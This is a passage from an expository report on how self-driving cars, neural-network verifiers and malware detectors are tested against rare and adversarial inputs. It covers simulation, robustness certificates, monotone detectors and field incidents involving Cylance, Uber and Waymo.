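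The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. If the final version has a new weakness, the predictor may give it a low probability, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will then often be too low. They suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing. These tests would expose a new weakness if it were common, but not if it were very rare.

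They also reran every starting condition that had caused a failure during training. This is easy to do and often worked well, but it found no failures for one of the humanoids. A system can learn to handle the exact cases on which it once failed and still fail on similar ones, so passing a test built from old failures is weak evidence of safety.

Uesato and colleagues call their approach adversarial evaluation, but their adversary may choose only starting conditions that could occur in ordinary use. This restriction makes the reweighting possible. A sticker designed to hide a stop sign has no natural rate of occurrence, so there is no p(x) to put in the formula. A tester can show in simulation that such an attack works but can't calculate a meaningful failure rate from it.

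### Traffic trained to be dangerous

Feng and colleagues found a way to use importance sampling in long, busy scenes. Most serious crashes involve few vehicles for a short time. In 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic came from crashes involving one or two vehicles. Their method therefore leaves nearly all the simulated traffic unchanged and alters only what selected vehicles do at critical moments. Only those changes affect a run's weight, which keeps the weights from varying wildly.

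The rest of the traffic imitates recorded drivers. Feng and colleagues used highway driving data from two University of Michigan collections, with about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes. For each situation, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres. Every second, each simulated vehicle picks a manoeuvre at random, with the frequencies counted for its current situation.

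In 2023 Feng and others published a faster version in *Nature*. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) explains that the researchers removed long periods of normal driving from the virtual drivers' training data, leaving the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. They then tested a real car, a Lincoln hybrid running Autoware, among virtual vehicles on a highway track and an urban track.

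Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles* reports evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in real traffic. The University of Michigan's figure of 99.99% fewer miles is a factor of 10,000. If the same factors applied to deaths, RAND's minimum of 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles, which a small test programme could drive.

These factors describe how quickly the estimate becomes precise, not whether it is right. Importance sampling corrects for the altered test distribution but assumes that p(x), the modelled frequency of each manoeuvre, is accurate. If the model makes drivers run red lights half as often as real drivers do, the estimate will include only about half of the resulting crashes, however long the test lasts. Liu and Feng stress that dangerous behaviour may have a probability of around one in a million, so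 even a tiny absolute error in the model can matter. They wrote in 2022 that existing models of behaviour were still far from accurate enough.

The method also needs a stand-in for the car under test, to predict which manoeuvres will endanger it. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, warn that the stand-in may cope with a situation that the real car handles badly. The test will then rarely produce that situation, and may underestimate the crash rate. Feng, who helped develop the method, is a co-author. The paper proposes using several stand-ins and adjusting the influence of each as results come in. This should help, provided at least one stand-in shares the real car's weakness.

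### Generated scenes

Newer simulators learn to generate sensor data as well as traffic. One kind, the world model, is a neural network that predicts, often as video, how a scene will develop after each action the car takes. Developers hope to use world models to create rare scenes that would be expensive to film or build by hand.

A conventional simulator keeps a list of every object it has placed, but a video generator may produce only images, which somebody then has to label. Zeng and Dong report that long generated sequences become blurred and that objects can disappear, move impossibly or look different from one camera to the next. If a generated pedestrian vanishes just before the car arrives, the test records no collision.

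*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses generation more cautiously, to complete real recordings. Many rare events are recorded only by dashcams, while driving models need views from several cameras. The system works out how the camera moved and then generates the missing side and rear views. These views scored 82 out of 100 for consistency with each other, compared with at most 19 for earlier methods. But consistent views can still be wrong, because the system cannot recover what was out of the camera's view, such as a cyclist beside the car.

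Liu and colleagues trained the driving model Alpamayo R1 on the completed recordings. They then tested it on 53 rare events in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds scenes in 3D and draws new camera images as the car moves.

| Additional training | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
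| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Generated views from both these events and Waymo recordings | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the score rose from 0.534 to 0.748 and collisions fell from 58.8% to zero. But training on random drives, with no generated images, accounts for 85% of the rise in the score and most of the fall in collisions. The generated views did almost as well as the real ones, which is the fairer comparison.

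The differences between the lower collision rates are probably too small to interpret. The percentages seem to be based on 17 or 18 cases rather than 53, since 5.6% is one in 18 and 11.1% is two in 18. If so, the rates of 0%, 5.6% and 11.1% differ by only one or two collisions, and a true collision rate of up to about 15% would be compatible with no collisions in 18 cases.

Adding the Waymo recordings improved the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones but lowered the score for complex intersections. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of Waymo scenes in which people or cones direct traffic. More generated data therefore helps only when it resembles situations the car handles poorly.

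### Measuring coverage and realism

Researchers have studied how to create dangerous scenarios far more than how to judge whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing for end-to-end driving systems, found 16 studies on generating critical scenarios and only one on the completeness of testing. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of practitioners at several companies, reports that they keep adding scenarios from road data and generators but have no reliable way to tell when the collection is comprehensive or realistic enough. One participant warned that critical scenarios found by optimisation or AI may not represent actual driving.

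Many of the measures researchers have proposed do not answer that question. *Learning from Risk* (2025) defines "long-tail coverage" as the share of generated scenes that pass thresholds on three measures. A thousand copies of one dangerous scene would score 100%, so the measure shows the share of unusual scenes but not their variety. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) scores generators on influence, reproducibility and quality, and states that nobody has validated these scores as predictors of driving safety.

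*WM-Cov* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most world-model studies, which judge the generator, for example by how realistic its videos look, rather than the range of situations its tests cover. The paper proposes checking coverage after generating the scenes and before counting the results as evidence. This is sensible because a request for a hundred different hazards may produce many nearly identical scenes. But coverage is always measured against a list of situations, so the check, like a driving dataset's fixed list of categories, misses situations that aren't on the list.

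### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can produce only what its builders or their data allow. The 2021 traffic model of Feng and colleagues draws only on data from highway driving in daylight on dry roads. Its vehicles choose their manoeuvres independently, complete every lane change within a second and never brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, roughly half of what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. More runs will not make this model produce a driver braking as hard as possible, a skid on a wet road or a mattress in the lane.

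A strength of simulation is that it can combine known conditions in ways nobody planned. Using only conditions their simulators could already produce, Uesato and colleagues found failures that even hundreds of thousands of random runs could miss. Developers can also add conditions that surprised them on the road, but only after those conditions have occurred at least once.

Another reply is to compare the simulator with recordings. Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 kilometres of traffic and found that speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched the recorded ones, while two standard models of driver behaviour gave unnatural results. This supports the simulator's model of everyday traffic, but provides almost no evidence about whether its crash rate is realistic. At the US rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, only about 0.02 crashes would be expected over that distance.

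Recordings of dangerous events provide a more relevant check. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a generator developed with about 500 real dangerous clips. Its designers held out a fifth of the clips for evaluation and compared the speeds and accelerations of generated vehicles with those in the real clips. Reconstructing recorded crashes would be a stricter test, because the simulator would have to reproduce a known outcome. However, both approaches rely mostly on the mistakes of human drivers, and an automated car may crash for reasons no human would, such as mistaking a reflection for a vehicle.

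Track tests use a real car instead of a simulated one, so errors in modelling its brakes and steering no longer matter. In the 2023 tests, however, the car's cameras and lidar could not detect the virtual vehicles around it. Those tests therefore examined how the car decides and moves, but not whether it would have detected the other vehicles.

Engineers can also use a track to check individual simulated failures, with dummies in place of people. If the car hits the dummy under the same conditions, the failure is real, even if the simulator is flawed. A simulated failure rate of one in a million is much harder to confirm, because engineers would have to repeat the successful runs on the track too, which would take as long as the testing that simulation was meant to replace.

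## Proofs and certificates of robustness

A simulator can run a million scenes without a failure and still miss the one an attacker would choose. A certificate covers every input in a stated set at once, including inputs nobody has generated. For a classifier f, an example x and a distance ε, the property researchers usually try to prove is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

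For images, the distance is commonly either the largest change to any single pixel value or the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Even a small image has too many altered versions within such a distance for a computer to try one by one, so a proof has to cover them all at once.

### A two-neuron example

Most of the networks that researchers verify use neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose a network has one input x and two such neurons,

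h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x),

and reports a pedestrian whenever its score, 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, is positive. At x = 0 the score is 1.5. The task is to prove that it stays positive for every x from −1 to 1.

An exact solver splits the problem into cases by whether each neuron is on or off. If x is positive, only h₁ is on, and the score is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is negative, only h₂ is on, and the score is 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5. If x is zero, both are off, and the score is 1.5. These cases cover every allowed input, so the property holds.

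The number of on-off combinations doubles with each neuron, and 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. According to Goodfellow and Papernot, the first verification system, from 2010, handled one hidden layer with fewer than a dozen neurons. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, handled much larger networks by exploiting the on-off structure and splitting into cases only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of their proofs took days, and some never finished.

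Bound propagation is faster. It computes a range for each neuron and passes the ranges forward through the network. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This negative bound doesn't prove robustness, because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which doesn't happen for any x. A better version tracks how each bound depends on x. Between −1 and 1, h₁ never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, without any splitting.

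In larger networks, even these bounds are often too loose. The best current programs therefore use branch and bound. They calculate bounds, and if the result is inconclusive, they split either one neuron into its two cases or the input range into smaller pieces, then calculate again.

### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of neural network verifiers compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182 with counterexamples. It and two other programs each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

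| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Full-size photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

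The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. If the permitted change is so small that few neurons can switch on or off, the bounds stay tight even in a huge network. The VGG16 problems ranged from altering one pixel to altering the whole image, and the winner proved them all. It proved nothing about the much smaller traffic-sign networks, which round their internal values to plus or minus one. Two of those three networks classify more than 95% of ordinary German signs correctly, but the problems involve only three images per network, too few to show how often such a network can be fooled.

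The good results on the malware problems reflect how easy those problems were. A deliberately simple program, written as a baseline, settled 149 of the 150. The overall success rate of 94% also depends on which problems people submitted, and some competing teams also submit problems.

A proof also depends on the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 competing programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave only one. Most of the 1,135 incorrect answers came from a single program, whose developer blames a late bug. The second-placed program, which two people wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave no incorrect answers.

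Under the rules, a claimed proof counts unless another program finds a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers of those problems had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof would be very hard to expose. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks, so its result on this set could be a real advance or a bug. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues aim to require every program to output a proof that others can check, which seems the right remedy.

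### Randomized smoothing

For large image classifiers, there is another route that needs no knowledge of the network's insides. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier out of an existing one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
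2. Run the original classifier on each copy.
3. Give the most common answer as the answer of the new, "smoothed" classifier.
4. Use the vote counts to calculate how far the image could change before another answer might win.

Let p_A be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image closer than the radius

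R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies around the altered image overlaps the cloud around the original. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the winner's share of the vote is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, moving the image by 0.5 leaves the winner with at least 91% of the vote. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the certificate extends no further. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because some classifier with the same shares would change its answer just beyond R.

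The distance is calculated from pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one value from black to white, or 100 values by 25 brightness steps out of 255 each. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values in a full-size photograph equally can change each by less than one step.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the largest radius that can be certified from them is about 3.8σ. More noise therefore allows larger certified radii but makes the image harder to recognise, as their results on 500 ImageNet photographs show.

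| Radius | Noise (σ) | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

In ordinary use, the smoothed classifier needs far fewer copies if it can decline to answer when the vote is close. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image and declined 12% of the time at the lowest noise level. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to force it to decline while staying within the certified radius. That may be acceptable for a malware scanner, which can send the file to an analyst, but not for a self-driving car approaching an obstacle.

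### Certificates for altered bytes

Gaussian noise makes little sense for programs, because a byte with the value 200 is no closer in meaning to 201 than to 7. The certifiable Windows detectors that Ponte and colleagues tested use two other kinds of vote.

In the first kind, the detector deletes or blanks out bytes at random in many copies of the file and classifies each copy. Suppose it deletes each byte with 97% probability and an attacker has inserted ten bytes. All ten disappear from 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of the copies, and the detector could have produced those same copies from the original file. If 95% of the original's copies were classified as malicious, at least 0.74 × 0.95, or 70%, of the altered file's copies must be too, so the majority result is still "malicious". By the same calculation, the guarantee holds for up to 21 inserted bytes. Deleting more bytes would raise this limit but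 leave the detector less of the file to classify.

The second kind divides the file into chunks, classifies each chunk separately, and takes a majority vote. If 10 of 12 chunks are classified as malicious, an attacker who can overwrite bytes in only three chunks leaves at least seven malicious votes, so the result doesn't change. The method uses no randomness, so the certificate is certain. This argument covers only overwriting, because inserting a byte near the start of the file shifts everything after it and may change every chunk.

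In Ponte and colleagues' benchmark, the best certifiable detector was a chunk-voting version of the ordinary network BBDNN. It came third overall, behind the decision trees and BBDNN itself. It nearly matched BBDNN on ordinary and newer files, but scored 0.58 under attack, compared with BBDNN's 0.79. It could still do worse under attack because the certificates cover only small changes, and each chunk of harmless content that an attack adds may produce another vote for "harmless". The detectors that use random deletion were also slow, since they must classify hundreds of copies of each file. BBDNN's deletion version took about three seconds per file, while the original took about a fiftieth of a second.

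Certification did help some weaker designs. Chunk-voting versions of two other networks ranked above the originals. Ponte and colleagues conclude that certification is not a winning strategy by default, and their results fit that conclusion.

### Detectors that added content cannot fool

A malware author can usually add as much harmless content as they like, so a certificate that covers changes of only a few dozen bytes is of little practical use. Monotone detectors address this by design, because adding content to a program can raise its malice score but never lower it.

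*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a detector of this kind for Android apps. MalSets represents an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A language model turns each string into numbers, and a small network converts these into 200 scores. For each score, MalSets keeps only the highest value across the app's strings. It then adds up the 200 maxima, using weights that cannot be negative.

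Suppose the most suspicious string in an app scores 0.9 on one of these measures. A hundred harmless strings that score 0.1 leave the maximum at 0.9. In a detector that adds up evidence for and against, a hundred strings worth −0.01 each would have cancelled the warning. If S is the app's set of strings and o is anything added to it, then

score(S together with o) ≥ score(S),

however much the attacker adds and however well they know the detector.

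Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month, they also trained each detector on 400 newly labelled apps, mostly those it classified with the least confidence. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps.

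| Detector | F1, no attack | Success of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone restriction | 0.481 | 96.5% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 0.436 | 100% |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% |
| Drebin | 0.305 | 100% |
| MonoGBT, the best earlier monotone detector | 0.239 | 0% |

None of the five attacks succeeded against MalSets. Given the proof, this mainly confirms that the software implements the mathematics correctly. MalSets' F1 score was a fifth lower than the unrestricted version's. Earlier monotone designs lost more. MonoGBT scored 37% below an ordinary detector of the same type, and a monotone version of DeepDrebin scored 65% below the original.

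A monotone detector cannot treat anything an app contains as evidence that the app is harmless. If a harmless app contains every string that a malicious one does, the detector must therefore score the harmless app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of the malware when the detector used only 10,000 selected strings, but 3% when it used them all. Using every string also helps against drift, since 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

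Whether MalSets is worth using despite its lower score in the absence of attacks depends on how often attackers alter their apps and whether analysts see the altered apps. In a further test, attackers altered every malicious app, and the altered apps could be among those that analysts labelled each month. The unrestricted version learned from them and still scored only 0.367, or 0.303 when attackers also tried to avoid the analysts' attention. MalSets stayed at 0.384. A simple average of periods with and without attacks suggests that MalSets would score higher overall only if attacks took up more than about 85% of the time, or 54% if attackers also tried to avoid attention. If analysts never saw the altered apps, the threshold would be much lower, because nearly all the attacks on the unrestricted version would succeed.

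The proof covers only additions. An attacker may be able to remove or disguise the suspicious strings without breaking the app, a problem the paper leaves open. Monotonicity also does not prevent poisoning of the training data. Herzog and colleagues tested only Android apps, and descriptions of Windows programs include features such as byte frequencies, which can fall when someone adds content.

### Changes of viewpoint and stickers

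The competition included one set of problems about a moving camera. The networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object in images of 32 by 56 pixels, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, such as a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis, which a car at 30 miles per hour covers in less than a millionth of a second.

The benchmark's task is hard partly because of how it defines the set of images to verify. It records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the camera movement and then lets all pixels vary independently between those limits. The resulting set contains many images that no camera movement could produce, and the proof has to cover them too.

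Proving the robustness of object detectors has also become feasible at a small scale. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of a cut-down version of the well-known detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. Each property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. This is a sensible requirement because a car does not need every box to stay the same.

Accuracy drops substantially even when the proofs cover only small changes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and for 66.0% there was a proof that the classification stayed correct when each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, classified 57.2% correctly and had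 proofs for 35.5%. Some images remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so the true robust accuracy may be slightly higher.

None of these certificates would cover a sticker on a road sign. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels in a colour image contains 300 values, and changing each by its full range moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 17. Cohen and colleagues' classifier could certify only 12% of photographs at a distance of 3. The chunk-voting argument suits stickers better, because a patch that overlaps 3 of 12 partial views can change at most three votes, whatever the patch looks like. But each vote is based on only a fragment of the scene, which makes distant or partly hidden objects harder to recognise.

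### What a certificate leaves open

Each certificate covers only inputs near an example that someone has supplied. If the test set contains no horse on a motorway, for instance, no certificate covers one. Goodfellow and Papernot objected in 2017 that nobody can list all the inputs near which a classifier should be stable, because nobody can imagine every input that will occur. Certified accuracy is therefore still measured on a test set. The 49% from 500 photographs has a margin of error of about four percentage points and applies only to photographs of the same kind.

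A system could instead compute a certificate for each input as it arrives. The certificate guarantees a correct answer only if the attacker started from an input that the model classifies correctly and moved it by less than the certified radius. The original then lies within the certified region and must get the same answer. But malware authors do not have to start from such an input or keep their changes that small.

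Researchers use small distances because people agree that such slight changes cannot alter the right answer, and because the mathematics is manageable. Goodfellow and Papernot note that the true region where the answer should stay the same is presumably larger and has an irregular shape that is hard to specify. Smoothing with symmetric noise certifies only a ball around the image, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to extend it to other shapes. A different shape can fit a particular attack better, but someone still has to decide which attacks to cover.

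The most basic limitation of certificates, which metamorphic tests share, is that they show that answers are consistent but not that they are right. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for whichever answer wins the vote. A program that called every file harmless would have a perfect certificate at any distance but detect no malware. Certified accuracy excludes such cases only because it compares each answer with a human label, so any errors in the labels also affect it.

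### Properties of the whole input space

One response is to prove a property for every possible input instead of only for inputs near chosen examples. The competition included 12 problems of this kind, called cersyve, about controllers that must keep a system within safe limits. The proof must show that, within a bounded space, every state the network treats as safe respects the limits and that, once in one of those states, the system cannot leave the set. α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted the other six. These problems need no labels because a formula defines what is safe.

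These networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and the proof relies on a mathematical model of how the system moves. More computing power may allow proofs for larger networks. A harder obstacle for perception is that nobody can write a formula for which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, the way engineers can write one for a safe following distance using positions and speeds.

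Some researchers avoid needing such a formula by attaching an image generator to the network. In one set of competition problems, the generator produces a camera view of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The second part of the network estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can then check every picture that a range of those numbers can produce, and the right answer is known because the distance was an input. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. This set of images is much more meaningful than a ball of slightly altered pixels, but the proof covers only what the generator can produce, which is the same weakness a simulator has.

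Monotone detectors offer a different guarantee, which holds for every app, including malware that nobody has seen yet. It requires only an accurate description of what the attacker can do, not a distance or a definition of malware. This makes it the most useful of these guarantees for malware, where adding content is easy and common. However, it does not ensure that the detector will recognise the malware in the first place, and MalSets, with an F1 score of 0.384, often misclassifies unaltered apps.

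## Evidence from detectors and driverless cars in use

Engineers choose the inputs for a laboratory test or a proof in advance, but once a product is in use, its inputs come from attackers and traffic. Failures in use are therefore the most direct evidence about rare and adversarial inputs. However, many failures go unnoticed, and usually nobody knows how many similar inputs the product handled correctly.

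### A commercial detector that passed known malware

In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber reported that it had made CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a learned classifier, accept malware it normally blocked. Skylight added content to each file without changing what the program did. The method worked on all ten programs in a list of the most common malware for May 2019, and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance, disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as universal and announced a fix within days.

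Skylight's researchers had to find the weakness only once, and it then worked on nearly every file they tried. This supports Goodfellow's view that attackers care most about errors that are easy to find and repeat. The finding doesn't show whether any criminal had discovered the weakness first. Monotone detectors such as MalSets can't be evaded by adding content to a file, but they lose some accuracy.

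### How real attackers evade detectors

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that criminals mostly use much simpler methods than researchers do. Part of their evidence came from phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. They looked at pages that a commercial machine-learning detector had difficulty with, and found that the pages' makers had used tricks such as cropping, blurring or masking a company's logo, which require no knowledge of the model's internal calculations.

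An attacker who can easily get past a detector has no reason to use a more sophisticated method. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point when they note that a vandal can put a bag over a stop sign. The demand for checking services like AVCheck also fits this argument.

This is good evidence of what attackers commonly do, but weaker evidence of what they could do. A page that evaded the detector completely might never have reached the researchers, and an analyst often can't tell from a finished file whether its author used optimisation or guesswork. Attackers may also change their methods if simple ones stop working. Still, Apruzzese and colleagues make a strong case that a company deciding what to fix first should start with the simple attacks.

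### What antivirus laboratories measure

Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST test antivirus products against current threats. In AV-Comparatives' Real-World Protection Test, testers run each product on an ordinary Windows computer with internet access and all the product's protective features switched on. They expose the computer to live malicious web addresses and record whether the product stops the attack at any stage. They also test the product on harmless software to count false alarms.

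This system-level test is more realistic than scoring a classifier on stored files. A product gets credit if it blocks the web address or stops the program after it starts, even if its classifier misjudged the file. The oracle is also better than a vote among antivirus products, because the testers can see whether the attack compromised the computer.

The scores are often too close to rank the best products. Suppose a laboratory tests two products against 400 live threats, and one stops them all while the other misses two. By the rule of three, the first product's miss rate could still be as high as 0.75%. The second product's measured rate is 0.5%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.8%. Related threats, such as several files from one criminal campaign, weaken the evidence further.

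A laboratory can also test only the threats it has found. It may never receive malware written for a single victim, and it may not receive malware that every product misses until someone discovers the damage. The scores therefore measure protection against attacks that circulate widely enough to be noticed. This is what most home users need to know, but it is much less useful to an organisation that expects targeted attacks.

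### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away.

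The software classified the pedestrian at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. It had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms, and had disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A safety operator sat behind the wheel but was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

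This case would count as a success in a simple tally of detected objects, because the car did detect something in the road. The unstable label caused harm through its effect on the prediction software. The other safeguards that might have prevented the death were switched off, delayed, or dependent on a person who was not paying attention.

### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is out. In 2025 some of Waymo's driverless taxis began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. Waymo explained why in a recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

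The company traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path.

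Waymo thus attributes the fault to prediction and yielding logic, not to perception. Testing whether the perception stack recognised school buses would probably have revealed nothing wrong. Testing the yielding feature under the old release would not have revealed the fault either, because the feature did not cause this behaviour until it was combined with a new prediction method.

The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo's own monitoring identified the event, and nobody issued a citation.

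NHTSA learned of the problem from the press. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first federal investigation on 17 October, cites a media report of an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, passing near students who were getting off. Waymo's filing doesn't make clear whether this was the event its monitoring had found. Although it had only one report, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

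Meanwhile, Waymo's engineers were investigating why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. They identified the cause in October and wrote a fix, and on 30 October a company safety committee decided to release it outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed the fix across the affected fleet between 5 and 17 November, after validation that the filing describes as successful. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reports no collisions.

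On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue, including figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall the vehicles. The company filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In practice it was a formality, since Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them.

### Whether the fix worked

Before Waymo filed the recall, the school district in Austin, Texas, wanted the company's cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, refers to 19 incidents that the district had documented and asks whether Waymo had agreed to keep its cars off the road at those times and whether it had fixed the software. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district told NHTSA that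 five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to resolve the issue. Waymo believed that its cars now performed better than human drivers in these situations.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, but for a different reason. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

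The software had stopped the car correctly, but the human agent it referred the case to overruled it, in effect giving it a wrong label. In any system that sends its doubtful cases to people, as malware detectors also do, human errors become part of the system's error rate. People may also make more errors on doubtful cases than on ordinary ones.

According to the NTSB, five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo therefore compares less badly with human drivers than the number of violations suggests, though a single stop can't establish how often either kind of driver makes this mistake.

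On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which is based on NHTSA's document RQ26006, reports that "a majority" of the incidents identified in the agency's earlier investigation came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the software fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) also reports, so the query is not itself a finding that the fix failed.

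The cars may have improved even though most of the incidents came after the fix. The fault was widespread for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period after it included most of a school year. If the fleet had passed 10 buses in 9 school weeks before the fix and 12 in 30 school weeks after it, most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 64%. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile would have fallen even more. But if the fix had dealt with every cause, there should have been almost no incidents after it.

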